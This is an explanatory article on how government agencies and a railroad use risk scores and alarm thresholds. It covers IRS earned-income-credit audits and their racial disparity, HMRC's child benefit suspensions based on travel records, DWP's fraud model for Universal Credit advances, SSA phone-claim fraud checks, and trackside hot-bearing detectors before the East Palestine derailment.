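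With these audits, Elzayn and colleagues could compare claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax. They counted all tax owed beyond what the return showed, including any overclaimed credit. They put claimants with no underreporting in one group and divided the rest into ten groups by amount. Black claimants had a higher audit rate in every group, so differences in underreporting can't fully explain the gap.

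Random audits also show where a risk score is wrong. The Dependent Database includes a measure of whether a claimed child fails the relationship or residence test. The team compared this measure with the results of random audits. Among claimants whom the audits classed as high-risk, the measure missed 76% of Black claimants and 84% of others. Among the remaining claimants, it wrongly marked 5% of Black claimants and 3% of others as high-risk. Both kinds of error raised the audit rate of Black claimants relative to others.

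Random audits are expensive. By the study's estimates, one of a simple EITC return costs $264 in examiner time, compared with $23 for an ordinary audit. Even a line-by-line check can miss hidden income, especially among the rich. But federal law requires agencies to measure improper payments, which effectively guarantees some random audits of EITC claims. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the estimated improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025.

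### Three returns and one audit

Suppose the IRS has time to audit one of three people who claimed the EITC:

- A cook without children has a 90% chance of having claimed $300 too much.
- A warehouse worker claims two children, but no record confirms that they live with him. There is a 60% chance that he is not entitled to his $5,000 credit.
- A self-employed painter reports very little income. There is a 50% chance that he is hiding enough to owe another $12,000, of which $2,000 is overclaimed credit and the rest is unpaid tax.

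| Return | Chance of an error | Expected overclaimed credit | Expected underreported tax of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | **90%** | $270 | $270 |
| Warehouse worker | 60% | **$3,000** | $3,000 |
| Painter | 50% | $1,000 | **$6,000** |

A system designed to find returns with errors flags the cook, one designed to find overclaimed credits flags the warehouse worker, and one designed to find all underreported tax flags the painter. The three systems could use the same data and make equally accurate predictions, and still flag different people only because their designers disagree about the purpose of an audit.

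In the study's data, an ordinary audit of an EITC return cost the IRS an average of $370 in examiner time if the return showed substantial business income, and $23 if it did not. If the painter's return showed substantial business income, the IRS could audit 16 people like the warehouse worker by mail for the same money, and expect to find $48,000 instead of $6,000. The $23 does not include the burden on the taxpayer, which the study, citing another estimate, puts at an average of 30 hours and $643 for an audit by mail.

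### Changing the objective on real returns

Elzayn and colleagues ran a similar comparison with real returns. They trained models on the random audits of EITC claimants, leaving race, age, sex and location out of the inputs, and then used each model to select the top 1.45% of claims, the share that the IRS audited. They also tested "oracle" versions, which rank returns by what the random audits found. No agency could use an oracle, but the comparison separates the effect of the objective from that of prediction errors.

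| Returns ranked by | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Underreported tax found per year | Examiner cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS practice in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – | – |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3 billion | $13 million |
| Predicted underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1 billion | $134 million |
| Actual overclaimed credits (oracle) | 2.31% | 1.23% | $4.0 billion | $23 million |
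| Actual underreported tax (oracle) | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.9 billion | $99 million |

Ranking returns by overclaimed credits nearly reproduced the IRS's racial disparity in audit rates. According to official documents, the Dependent Database is meant to find people who do not qualify for such credits. Ranking by all underreported tax found 79% more money and reversed the disparity, with other claimants audited at almost four times the rate of Black claimants. Many people might consider that no fairer than the existing disparity. Elzayn and colleagues suggest moving "at least in part" towards targeting all underreported tax.

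The objective matters because Black and other claimants tend to make different errors. The random audits found a wrongly claimed dependent on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. A likely reason for the gap is that unmarried people can't claim a partner's child, even if they help support the child, and Black Americans are less likely to be married. The largest underpayments came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. Hiding income can lead to larger underpayments because an overclaimed credit can't exceed the maximum credit.

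When the models counted all underreported tax, predicting whether a return was wrong by at least $100 led to a higher audit rate for Black claimants, relative to others, than predicting how many dollars were wrong, but it narrowed the disparity when the models counted only overclaimed credits. The 2023 working paper had listed minimizing the no-change rate among the policies that tend to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers, but the published version concludes that this choice does not explain the gap, given the IRS's focus on credits.

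This choice of what to predict may matter more for how audits are distributed by income. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), an earlier study of IRS audit models, called it "highly consequential" and found that replacing simple models with more flexible ones that predict whether a return is wrong moved audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. Better predictions of whether a return is wrong, rather than how much tax is owed, can therefore move audits away from the largest debts.

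Prediction errors widened the racial gap further. The gap between Black and other claimants was 1.75 percentage points with predictions, but would have been 1.08 with perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits. Missing records may be one cause. The birth records that the IRS uses lack the father's Social Security number for 54% of children claimed by Black taxpayers and 37% of those claimed by others, so they may not show that a father is entitled to claim his child. When the team removed six inputs that were unevenly distributed by race, its credit model performed about as well and produced a much smaller disparity.

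The broader objective is better if only revenue matters. Moving from the credit model to the one for all underreported tax would cost an extra $121 million in examiner time and find another $1.8 billion, though these sums ignore appeals and debts that the IRS never collects. But the credit model finds about $175 for each dollar of examiner time, compared with about $31 for the broader model. A finance minister who can hire more examiners should want the broader model, while a manager with a fixed staff could reasonably prefer the credit model. When the researchers held the share of business returns at its existing level, the broader objective still produced a smaller disparity than IRS practice, but it selected more Black claimants than without the limit.

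The IRS has other reasons to look for overclaimed credits. Every year it must give the White House budget office a plan to reduce improper payments, and EITC audits have been part of that plan. Tax that a painter never pays is not a payment by the government, so it does not appear in the improper-payment statistics. Yet Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other errors. In recent years the agency's planners had usually tried to maximize dollars, whereas its scoring model predicted only whether an audit would change the return.

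### The IRS response, and selection since 2023

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that the IRS's initial findings supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers at a disproportionate rate. He said that the agency was considering whether to select cases on broader tax issues instead of EITC overclaims. In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) announced three steps:

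- It would substantially reduce the number of audits by mail that focused on the EITC and three other refundable credits in fiscal year 2024.
- It had changed how the scoring process used information about where children live. Tests suggested that this would find more money per audit and reduce the disparity.
- It was testing two alternative ways of selecting EITC cases and would publish the results.

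By the study's lower estimates for 2014, halving the audits of EITC claimants, with no other change, would have reduced the ratio for all taxpayers only from 2.9 to about 2.2. A Black claimant would still have been 2.9 times as likely to be audited as a non-Black claimant.

In 2024 the IRS replaced the old scoring model with one based on machine learning, which it tested on the money found as well as the no-change rate. GAO reported that the new model chose largely different returns and had a lower no-change rate. But the model also selected many people who did not respond or did not send enough proof, so GAO warned that it might still reflect biases. Some risk scores in the database differed by sex and had not changed since 2001. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, which included excluding non-responses from the no-change rate and checking the reliability of its child support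 and birth records.

The basic process is still in place. According to the IRS's internal manual, audits by mail still come mainly from risk scores, and an office called Refundable Credits Program Management maintains the criteria. The manual's 2025 changes still refer to returns selected by the Dependent Database's rules.

Staffing has changed more. Between 2010 and 2019 the IRS lost 15% of the examiners who conduct audits by mail and 25–40% of those who conduct them in person, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*. In fiscal year 2025 it lost thousands more auditors and other staff, and its audits brought in $3.5 billion less, according to CBS News in *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Audits of hidden business income need the most experienced examiners, so these losses make it harder to adopt the objective that would find the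 most money. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that the IRS could conduct more of these audits by mail, such as by requesting proof of business deductions.

*IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reports that by September 2026 audits still fell overwhelmingly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers, and that middle earners were the least likely to be audited. Audit rates by income can't show whether the new model has narrowed the racial gap. Researchers would have to repeat the estimates based on names and neighborhoods for returns filed since 2024, and they would need new random audits to see which errors the model misses.

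## Benefit fraud flags in Britain and the United States

Between August and October 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped paying child benefit to 23,794 families because airline records suggested that they had left the country. About 14,400 of them were entitled to the money. HMRC has since apologised, paid the arrears and changed its procedure.

When a system flags a claim, an agency can keep paying while it investigates, or suspend payment until it finishes. The two methods find roughly the same fraud, but the second leaves innocent claimants without income during the investigation.

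### Twelve weeks without a return flight

Child benefit goes to about 6.9 million families and cost £13.3 billion in 2024–25. Claimants must live in the UK and be responsible for a child. HMRC checks this when a family first claims, but it may hear nothing more until the child turns 16, so a family that moves abroad without telling HMRC can receive payments for years. HMRC originally estimated that it lost £10–30 million a year to such families, out of £270 million lost to all fraud and error in the benefit.

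The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the body that audits government departments for Parliament, describes how HMRC tried to find these families:

1. HMRC sends claimants' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry.
2. The Home Office matches them with the passenger details that airlines submit before each flight.
3. It returns the names of claimants who appear to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more.
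4. HMRC removes some of them, such as civil servants posted overseas.
5. HMRC stops the remaining claimants' payments and gives them a month to prove that they live in the UK.
6. If a claimant doesn't reply, HMRC ends the claim.

Claimants can usually keep Child Benefit for up to eight weeks abroad, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. Airlines' advance records include people who never boarded, and the Home Office had no border data on arrivals or departures that it could share, so the system measured how long a person had gone without a recorded return. That could be very different from time abroad. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports that Simon Pilbrow took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying from and back to Heathrow. Two years later, HMRC told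 him that it had no record of his return.

The Home Office had advised HMRC that the data could not establish anyone's residency on their own, and HMRC followed this advice in its pilot, which ran from March to December 2024. It sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got 4,262 matches. Experienced staff then checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax from wages, for evidence that claimants still had a British job, and removed 527 people. Other checks, such as whether the claimant was already under investigation, removed 79 more. HMRC stopped payments to the remaining 3,656 and found 61% of them ineligible. The other 1,411 were eligible and had temporarily lost their payments.

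HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in incorrect payments and that the whole scheme would save £14 for every £1 spent. The government usually expects savings of at least £3 for every £1.

### Dropping the employment check

HMRC had planned to use staff experienced in checking tax credits for the full rollout. They were not available in time, so it used temporary staff, judged the PAYE check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the enquiry. Operations, analysis and policy staff made this decision at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official had overall responsibility for the scheme. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but its remit did not cover what HMRC did with the matches, and HMRC did not tell the board about the change.

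The workshop also replaced the letter to people who had travelled to the European Economic Area with one containing 73 questions. In a third change, which nobody had decided on, the Home Office's matches went back five years instead of 12 months. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* describes a mother, Sharna Vincent, who had booked a trip to Portugal for October 2023 and cancelled it because of a serious illness. She received her letter in October 2025. A 12-month search would not have covered her trip or Pilbrow's.

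| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 | Second rollout, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel records | flights | flights | flights, ferries, Channel Tunnel |
| PAYE check | before payments stop | after payments stop | before any letter |
| When payments stop | at once | at once | after a month without a reply |
| Questions in first letter | 14 | 73 for Europe, 18 elsewhere | 15 |
| Enquiries | 3,656 | 23,794 | almost 4,100 by late July |
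| Found ineligible | 61% | 39% | almost half of 650 closed cases |

The missing PAYE check explains only part of the harm. In late October 2025 HMRC trained its temporary staff to run a simplified version, which led it to reinstate 5,327 payments by mid-November. Had they run it at the start, HMRC would have stopped payments to 18,467 families instead of 23,794, and about half of those 18,467 would still have been eligible. The simplified check was less rigorous than the pilot's and tended to favour the claimant, so the pilot's check might have spared fewer people.

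Families in Northern Ireland fared worst. Many fly out of Belfast and come home through the Republic of Ireland, across a land border, so airline records don't show their return. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), reported in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee that 744 (90%) of the 826 Northern Irish claimants in the first rollout were eligible.

HMRC defended stopping payments at once by citing its practice in similar small exercises, and it took the pilot's 61% as confirmation. Under the rule for setting alert thresholds, stopping payments is the better course at 61% even if wrongly withholding a month's benefit is one and a half times as bad as wrongly paying it. At 39%, wrongly paying it would have to be at least 1.6 times as bad as wrongly withholding it for stopping to be the better course, and for Northern Irish families it would have to be nine times as bad.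 An internal audit found that nobody had formally assessed the risks or considered how much risk HMRC was willing to take.

Continuing to pay the 9,300 ineligible families during a month's notice would have cost little compared with the roughly £60 million that HMRC estimates the first rollout saved. At 2026–27 rates of £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each further one, the cost would have been £1.1 million if each family had one child and £1.8 million if each had two. HMRC could have tried to recover that money.

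### How HMRC found out

HMRC tracked how many incorrect claims it found and the losses it prevented. It had no direct measure of how claimants were faring, and complaints about child benefit did not rise. The warning sign was a rise in phone calls about the scheme, from 132 handled in the week of 15 September to 3,205 in the week of 27 October. HMRC recognised around the middle of October that it needed to act, but it opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week, and did not stop opening them until the end of the month.

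HMRC then let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, gave them four more weeks to reply and offered compensation for proven loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people. It could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average to get their money back. It had finished 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, which left about 1,000 eligible families waiting into the new year.

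The share of ineligible claims is also uncertain. By the end of December, about 1,000 of the 13,800 closed cases had ended in a finding of ineligibility. Two months later, 9,600 of 23,300 had. HMRC ends the claims of people who don't reply, as the IRS does with unanswered audit letters, and the totals in Marks's letter do not separate them from people who were shown to be living abroad. Some of those who didn't reply had probably left the country and never saw HMRC's letter. But the number of families found ineligible fell from 9,600 to 9,300 by July as claimants asked HMRC to reconsider and supplied more evidence. The easier telephone route may have let through some people who had in fact moved abroad.

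HMRC says it made no automated decisions, because its staff opened each enquiry and suspended each payment. Whether a decision was automated can affect a claimant's legal rights, but it made little difference to Vincent, because without the employment check the staff had hardly any information they could use to overrule a match.

HMRC ordered the internal audit and also created a working group led by directors to oversee child benefit checks. The data-sharing board now asks agencies every year whether they have changed anything. Marks accepted all of the National Audit Office's recommendations, including one to monitor claimants' experience as well as the amount of fraud found.

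The share of ineligible cases in the second rollout is provisional, because HMRC had closed only 650 of almost 4,100 enquiries. Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million forecast for its first five years. To make up some of the shortfall, HMRC proposes to search a longer period for absences. It did this by accident in 2025, but now promises safeguards, such as excluding absences that ended before the family's claim began.

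### The model that screens Universal Credit advances

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays most other British benefits. People claiming Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for a repayable advance to cover the wait for their first payment. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25.

Advances are attractive to fraudsters because DWP has to pay quickly. In a letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, DWP's permanent secretary, Sir Peter Schofield (2025), cited an earlier estimate of around 100,000 fraudulent advance claims in 18 months, worth £100–150 million. According to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, a machine-learning model trained on past fraud has scored each request since about 2022, and requests above a threshold go to a member of staff.

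DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the model, describes two precautions that HMRC's scheme lacked. Reviewers are not told a request's score or that the model picked it. They also receive a random sample of low-scoring requests, which discourages them from assuming that everything in the queue is fraudulent and lets DWP check for fraud the model missed.

A flag holds up the advance until a reviewer has decided. Flagged requests that staff approved were delayed by a median of one day, while unflagged requests were typically paid the same day. DWP used to be harsher, routinely putting claims on hold when its software flagged them, according to the news report *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. It stopped after what the senior official Neil Couling called "feedback from claimants and elected representatives".

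DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as a random sample. How often its flags are correct also depends on how common fraud is. If 2% of requests were fraudulent, about 94% of the model's flags would be wrong.

According to Schofield's letter, staff rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged over three years, which directly saved less than £5 million. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the anti-surveillance campaign group Big Brother Watch, says that the model scores almost a million requests a year, so roughly one request in 430 was flagged and then rejected. DWP estimates that fraud and error in advances for 2024–25 was between zero and £60 million. The model stops less than 3% of it if the true figure is near £60 million, and has little fraud left to find if the figure is near zero.

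Schofield could not narrow the range because DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries into advances. He argued that the department's controls as a whole had indirectly prevented far more fraud than the model's own total. This may well be true, since fraudsters who expect a check may not apply, but those savings cannot be attributed to the model.

### Testing the model for bias

DWP compared how often the model flagged different groups in 2024–25 and how often staff then rejected the flagged requests. It published the ratios between groups but not the underlying rates. The last column below shows what the ratios would mean if the model flagged 100 of every 10,000 requests from the comparison group and 30 of those flags were correct, leaving 70 false alarms.

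| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag is correct | False alarms per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 106 |
| Aged 45–54 | aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 100 |
| Aged 55–65 | aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 231 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 161 |
| Couples | single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 77 |
| People reporting an illness | people reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 31 |

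People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35–44, and their flags were correct less than a quarter as often. The older group made up only 0.1% of the data, so DWP advises caution about that result.

DWP regards a result as good if the two ratios move in the same direction. It was satisfied with the result for couples because both ratios are below one. But a flag on a couple is correct only a quarter as often as a flag on a single person, so couples could face more false alarms despite getting fewer flags. The result for non-UK nationals does not pass DWP's test, even though their flags are about as accurate as anyone else's. The clearest failure is among people aged 55–65, whom the model flags much more often but much less accurately.

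Even with equal accuracy, non-UK nationals would face more than twice as many false alarms as UK nationals on the assumptions in the table. The IMA (2026), a British body that protects the rights of European citizens, accepted on the basis of classified material that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. The IRS didn't use race either, but its audits still fell more heavily on Black taxpayers.

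The test has two other limits. It counts a flag as correct whenever staff reject the request, so a mistaken rejection improves the model's score. And DWP could test only one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, age, because too few of the people flagged had answered its optional equality questions. An internal analysis from February 2024 had already found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In its published assessment, DWP found "minimal concerns of discrimination" but promised to retrain the model.

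### DWP's case for looking

DWP argues that its only alternatives to scoring requests are doing nothing and demanding evidence from every applicant, which would delay all the honest ones. HMRC made the same argument against asking 6.9 million families to confirm their eligibility regularly. Both are right that risk scoring bothers fewer people, but adding up the burden hides the difference between a short form that takes every family a few minutes and HMRC's method, which left 14,400 families without payments for weeks.

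DWP overpaid £9.9 billion in benefits in the year to March 2026, or 3.2% of its benefit spending, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which summarises a letter to the Public Accounts Committee. The overpayment rate for Universal Credit was 8.5%, down from a peak of 14.7% in 2021–22.

The advances model has contributed little to recovering this money directly. Much more comes from Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff go through existing Universal Credit claims. DWP says it has reviewed over a million cases this way and stopped more than £1 billion in incorrect payments. In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that DWP did not use "algorithm driven risk scoring" to choose the cases (reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, 2024). A risk score for these reviews would affect far more money and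 far more claimants than the one for advances does.

Members of Parliament have had trouble getting error rates. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share DWP had upheld, and how the results differed by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It listed planned savings of £14.6 billion by 2030–31 and a fall in benefit fraud from 3.0% to 2.2%, but none of the figures Spencer had asked for. The statement about referrals is compatible with DWP's use of the advances model, which sends requests to a reviewer who decides whether to pay.

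### Three days for every telephone claim

In March 2025 the US Social Security Administration announced that people could no longer file claims by phone. It later allowed phone claims for retirement pensions, but made every phone applicant wait while it looked for fraud. An engineer from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, said on television that 40% of calls to change bank details came from fraudsters. The agency's actual figure was that 40% of direct-deposit fraud involved a phone call. For example, if 10 of 25 such frauds involved a phone call and there were 10,000 genuine calls, 40% of the frauds would involve a call, but only about 0.1% of calls would be fraudulent.

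The agency soon backed down and reopened its phone lines to all claims on 14 April, with an anti-fraud check in the background. The check looked for "patterns and anomalies" in the applicant's account, according to PLANADVISER's *Amid Some Confusion, Social Security Begins Use of New Anti-Fraud Measures*, and anyone it flagged had to prove their identity in person. The Signal's *Social Security set to improve phone claim processing* (2025) reported that the agency expected to flag perhaps 70,000 of 4.5 million phone claims a year, or 1.6%.

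Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025) reports the results of a fraud check at the Social Security Administration, based on an internal document from May. The check flagged fewer than 1% of more than 110,000 claims, and only two had a high probability of being fraudulent. The agency held claims for three days to run the check, and its processing of retirement claims slowed by 25%. If all 110,000 claims were held for three days, applicants waited 330,000 extra days in total, or 165,000 for each probable fraud. The document counts only the frauds that the check found, so it can't be used to determine how many the check missed.

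The Social Security Administration dropped the hold within weeks of introducing it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025), but kept the check and said it would refine the check to flag only the most likely frauds. The hold had caused most of the delay, and it applied to the 99% of applicants the system did not flag.

In its defence, the agency pointed to a separate set of checks on people who phoned to change their bank details, which had flagged over 20,000 Social Security numbers in a month and saved an estimated $19.9 million. Up to 72% of the people flagged did not try again, which a spokesperson called "a strong indicator that many attempts may not have been legitimate". Some of them may have been pensioners who gave up. As with the unanswered letters from HMRC and the IRS, an abandoned request does not show whether the person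 was dishonest or discouraged.

The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on a podcast that the way to find a fraudster was to stop payments, because "whoever screams is the one stealing" (Fortune, 2025). HMRC unintentionally tested this idea and got the opposite result, because people who had been wrongly cut off had the most reason to call. Excluding the 5,327 families reinstated through the PAYE check, about 7,500 of the cases it closed by the end of December were eligible and 1,000 were not.

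### Payments returned and leads for prosecutors

An agency can most easily justify stopping a payment first when it has little hope of recovering the money. In *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*, Weidinger (2026) argues for more data matching and notes that the American programme that paid unemployment aid during the pandemic had an improper payment rate of 36%.

The US Treasury, which issues payments on behalf of other federal agencies, now checks them against government records before sending the money. By July 2026 it had screened over 885 million payments worth about $2.77 trillion. It found more than 4,900, or about one in 180,000, addressed to people its records listed as dead. These were worth about $99 million. The Treasury stopped the payments and returned them to the agencies that had ordered them, which then reviewed them.

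The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that favours smaller government, took the results as evidence that better screening can save billions of dollars a year. The $99 million flagged in about 16 months does not support that by itself, although the Treasury can screen for other problems too. MyChesCo's *Treasury Flags $99 Million in Payments to Deceased People* also points out that the Treasury did not describe all of the flagged payments as fraudulent or improper. Calculating the system's precision would require each agency to report how many of the flagged payees were really dead.

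The burden of correcting a false death record falls first on the living payee. OpenGrants' *Do Not Pay Federal Payment Verification Runs Four Times*, a guide for organisations that receive grants, says legitimate recipients usually run into trouble because of outdated data. A law that takes effect on 27 December 2026 will require notification of erroneous death records.

The screening belongs to a wider system called Do Not Pay. Ortiz (2026) reports in *An Overview of the Do Not Pay System*, written for Congress's research service, that some agencies using it say it does not reduce their improper payments. One reason may be that it lacks some of the information needed to judge whether someone is eligible for a loan, for example. A bill in the US Congress would let the Treasury return any payment that fails its verification requirements. Agencies could apply for exemptions if they had a plan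 to fix the problem, but the Treasury would set the requirements and so decide which payments other agencies had to look at again.

The Justice Department's National Fraud Detection Center, launched in August 2026, uses data to find suspects. The Department of Justice (2026) describes it as a prosecutor-led team from several agencies that will "generate criminal leads". The committee that oversaw pandemic spending is contributing its data and analysts, according to PRAC (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned its clients that the government might now identify misconduct before any whistleblower reports it. Unlike a whistleblower's report, which starts with something the person has seen, the center's leads depend on which patterns its analysts choose to search for.

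The launch notice gives no error rate and no procedure for reviewing a lead. Here a flag starts an investigation, and a person or company wrongly suspected faces legal fees and worry if they know about it, though often they will not. HMRC learned of its mistake because thousands of families phoned when their payments stopped. If prosecutors quietly drop a bad lead, nobody outside the center will be able to complain.

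## Overheating train bearings and who sets the alarm temperature

On the evening of 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train passed three trackside heat detectors in eastern Ohio. One of its wheel bearings was 38°F hotter than the outside air at the first detector, 103°F hotter at the second and 253°F hotter at the third. Only the third detector warned the crew. They began to brake, but the axle was about to fail, and 38 cars derailed in East Palestine, including 11 tank cars carrying hazardous materials.

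Nobody died, but three days later the local incident commander had contractors vent and burn five tank cars of vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make plastic, which sent a mushroom cloud over the town. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the burn was unnecessary. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them.

Public agencies ran the systems that scored tax returns and benefit claims, but a private company ran the railroad's system and chose how hot a bearing had to get before the system alerted the crew. The federal regulator had no rule on the subject.

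### Alerts to Atlanta and alarms to the crew

Each axle of a freight car turns in two bearings, one at either end. A failing bearing heats up and can eventually destroy the end of the axle. Because bearings are sealed, a failing one often shows no outward sign, such as leaking lubricant, according to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety (*FRA makes safety recommendations for hotbox detector warnings*). Railroads therefore install hot bearing detectors, or "hotbox" detectors, which measure the heat of each bearing as a train passes.

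Norfolk Southern's system sent an "alert" to a desk in Atlanta, where one analyst worked a 12-hour shift, and an "alarm" by radio to the train's crew. England's syndromic surveillance service used the two words the other way round.

| Reading above outside temperature | Notice | Recipient | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90°F or more, if the reading also met a statistical condition | alert | analyst in Atlanta | monitor the bearing, if the alert was low priority |
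| 170°F to 200°F | alarm | crew | stop and inspect |
| above 200°F | critical alarm | crew | stop and remove the car from the train |

The system also raised an alarm if one bearing was at least 115°F hotter than the other bearing on the same axle. A bearing that read 103°F could not have met that test unless the other bearing was colder than the air.

The three detectors stood at mileposts 79.9, 69.01 and 49.81, about 11 and 19 miles apart. The first reading was below every threshold. The second, near Salem, produced a low-priority alert in Atlanta, but the analyst did not see it because he was handling higher-priority alerts. Moon and Guha describe this weakness of strict ranking.

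A second analyst would probably not have prevented the derailment. Even if the first analyst had seen the alert, the company's procedure called only for monitoring the train, not stopping it. The next reading came from the detector at East Palestine, and by then the crew was getting the same information by radio.

Norfolk Southern said its detectors in the area had been operating normally, according to Insurance Journal's *Earlier Warning Might Have Spared Ohio a Derailment, NTSB Says* (2023). The investigation gives no reason to doubt this. The NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024) attributes the late warning to the difficulty of measuring the temperature inside a bearing, the company's operating procedures and the distance between detectors, none of which even a perfectly working detector could have overcome.

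### A definition from the billing rules

The NTSB compared the six largest US railroads and found that the alarm threshold for a single bearing ranged from 136°F to 200°F above the outside temperature. A bearing 150°F above the outside temperature would have stopped a train on the strictest railroad but not on Norfolk Southern. Freight cars often pass from one railroad to another during a trip, so a reading that is acceptable on one railroad could stop the train on the next. None of the six settings would have stopped the train when its bearing read 103°F.

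Witnesses told the NTSB that the industry's definition of an overheated bearing came from its billing rules. Railroads haul many cars they do not own, and when a railroad replaces a part on another company's car, the two companies need to agree on who pays. A fixed temperature settles that question, but it is not necessarily the temperature at which a bearing becomes dangerous.

Witnesses also said that railroads balance safety against unnecessary stops. As a rough illustration, a train of 150 cars has 1,200 bearings and would generate 24,000 readings on a 300-mile trip with a detector every 15 miles. If a lower threshold wrongly flagged one healthy bearing in every 100,000 readings, and the errors were independent, about one trip in five would include at least one needless stop. The English outbreak system has the same multiple-testing problem with diseases.

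The best alarm threshold depends on the costs of false alarms and misses, and so on whose costs the railroad counts. Suppose a stop costs the railroad $10,000, and a derailment costs it $10 million and costs the people nearby another $40 million. A railroad that counts only its own losses should stop a train when the chance of a derailment exceeds about one in 1,000. If it counts everyone's losses, it should stop the train when the chance exceeds about one in 5,000. Lawsuits and fines narrow this gap by making railroads pay for some of the damage to others, but a railroad that expects to pay less than the full amount will still tend to set the threshold too high.

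Unnecessary stops also inconvenience the public, since a long train can block road crossings while its crew inspects it. Members of Congress have heard complaints about blocked crossings too. *Amendment Offered by Mr. Nehls of Texas* (Nehls, 2026), a House rail safety amendment with a section on defect detectors, also requires a study of 20 of the country's most frequently blocked crossings.

### Would a lower threshold have stopped the train?

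If Norfolk Southern had set its alarm at 100°F, the crew would have received a warning at Salem, 19 miles before East Palestine. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said three weeks after the derailment that the board could recommend lower thresholds. By the time it finished its investigation in 2024, the board was more cautious and said research must show whether lower thresholds would help.

Detectors can read misleadingly low, which is the reason for the caution. Heat from a burning bearing can take a while to reach the outside of the axle, where a detector can measure it (Fortune, 2024). The bearing may therefore have been much hotter than 103°F inside when it passed Salem.

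That makes the reading a poor guide to which bearings are failing. A lower threshold may catch serious faults that produce only modest readings, but if failing and healthy bearings often give similar readings, it will also stop many trains whose bearings are healthy. It may still miss bearings that heat up quickly between detectors. To choose a good threshold, a railroad would need to know how often bearings that read 100°F go on to fail and how often they cool down again. A railroad that inspects bearings only after an alarm learns little about the ones below its threshold.

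The distance between detectors matters as well. A detector halfway between Salem and East Palestine would have read about 178°F if the bearing's reading rose by the same number of degrees every mile, or about 161°F if it rose by the same percentage every mile. Nobody knows how it actually rose, but these two guesses fall on either side of Norfolk Southern's 170°F threshold. Either way, the strictest of the six railroads, at 136°F, would have stopped the train, and a railroad that waited for 200°F would have let it continue. The differences between the companies' thresholds, which didn't matter at Salem, could have decided the outcome ten miles later.

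A system could also measure how much a bearing has heated up since the last detector. This one had gained 65°F in 11 miles, a change that a threshold for single readings doesn't measure. To set an alarm for such a change, a railroad would still need to know how often healthy bearings warm up by that amount.

### Promises, recommendations and a stalled bill

After the derailment, the six largest railroads promised to install detectors an average of 15 miles apart and to stop a train whenever a bearing reads more than 170°F above the outside temperature. That lowered the threshold for any railroad that had been using 200°F. But Norfolk Southern's alarm was already set at 170°F, and the gaps of 11 and 19 miles between its three detectors already averaged 15. Fortune judged that both measures seemed unlikely to have changed this derailment. An average is a weak standard because a railroad can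 meet it and still leave long gaps, where a bearing is most likely to fail undetected.

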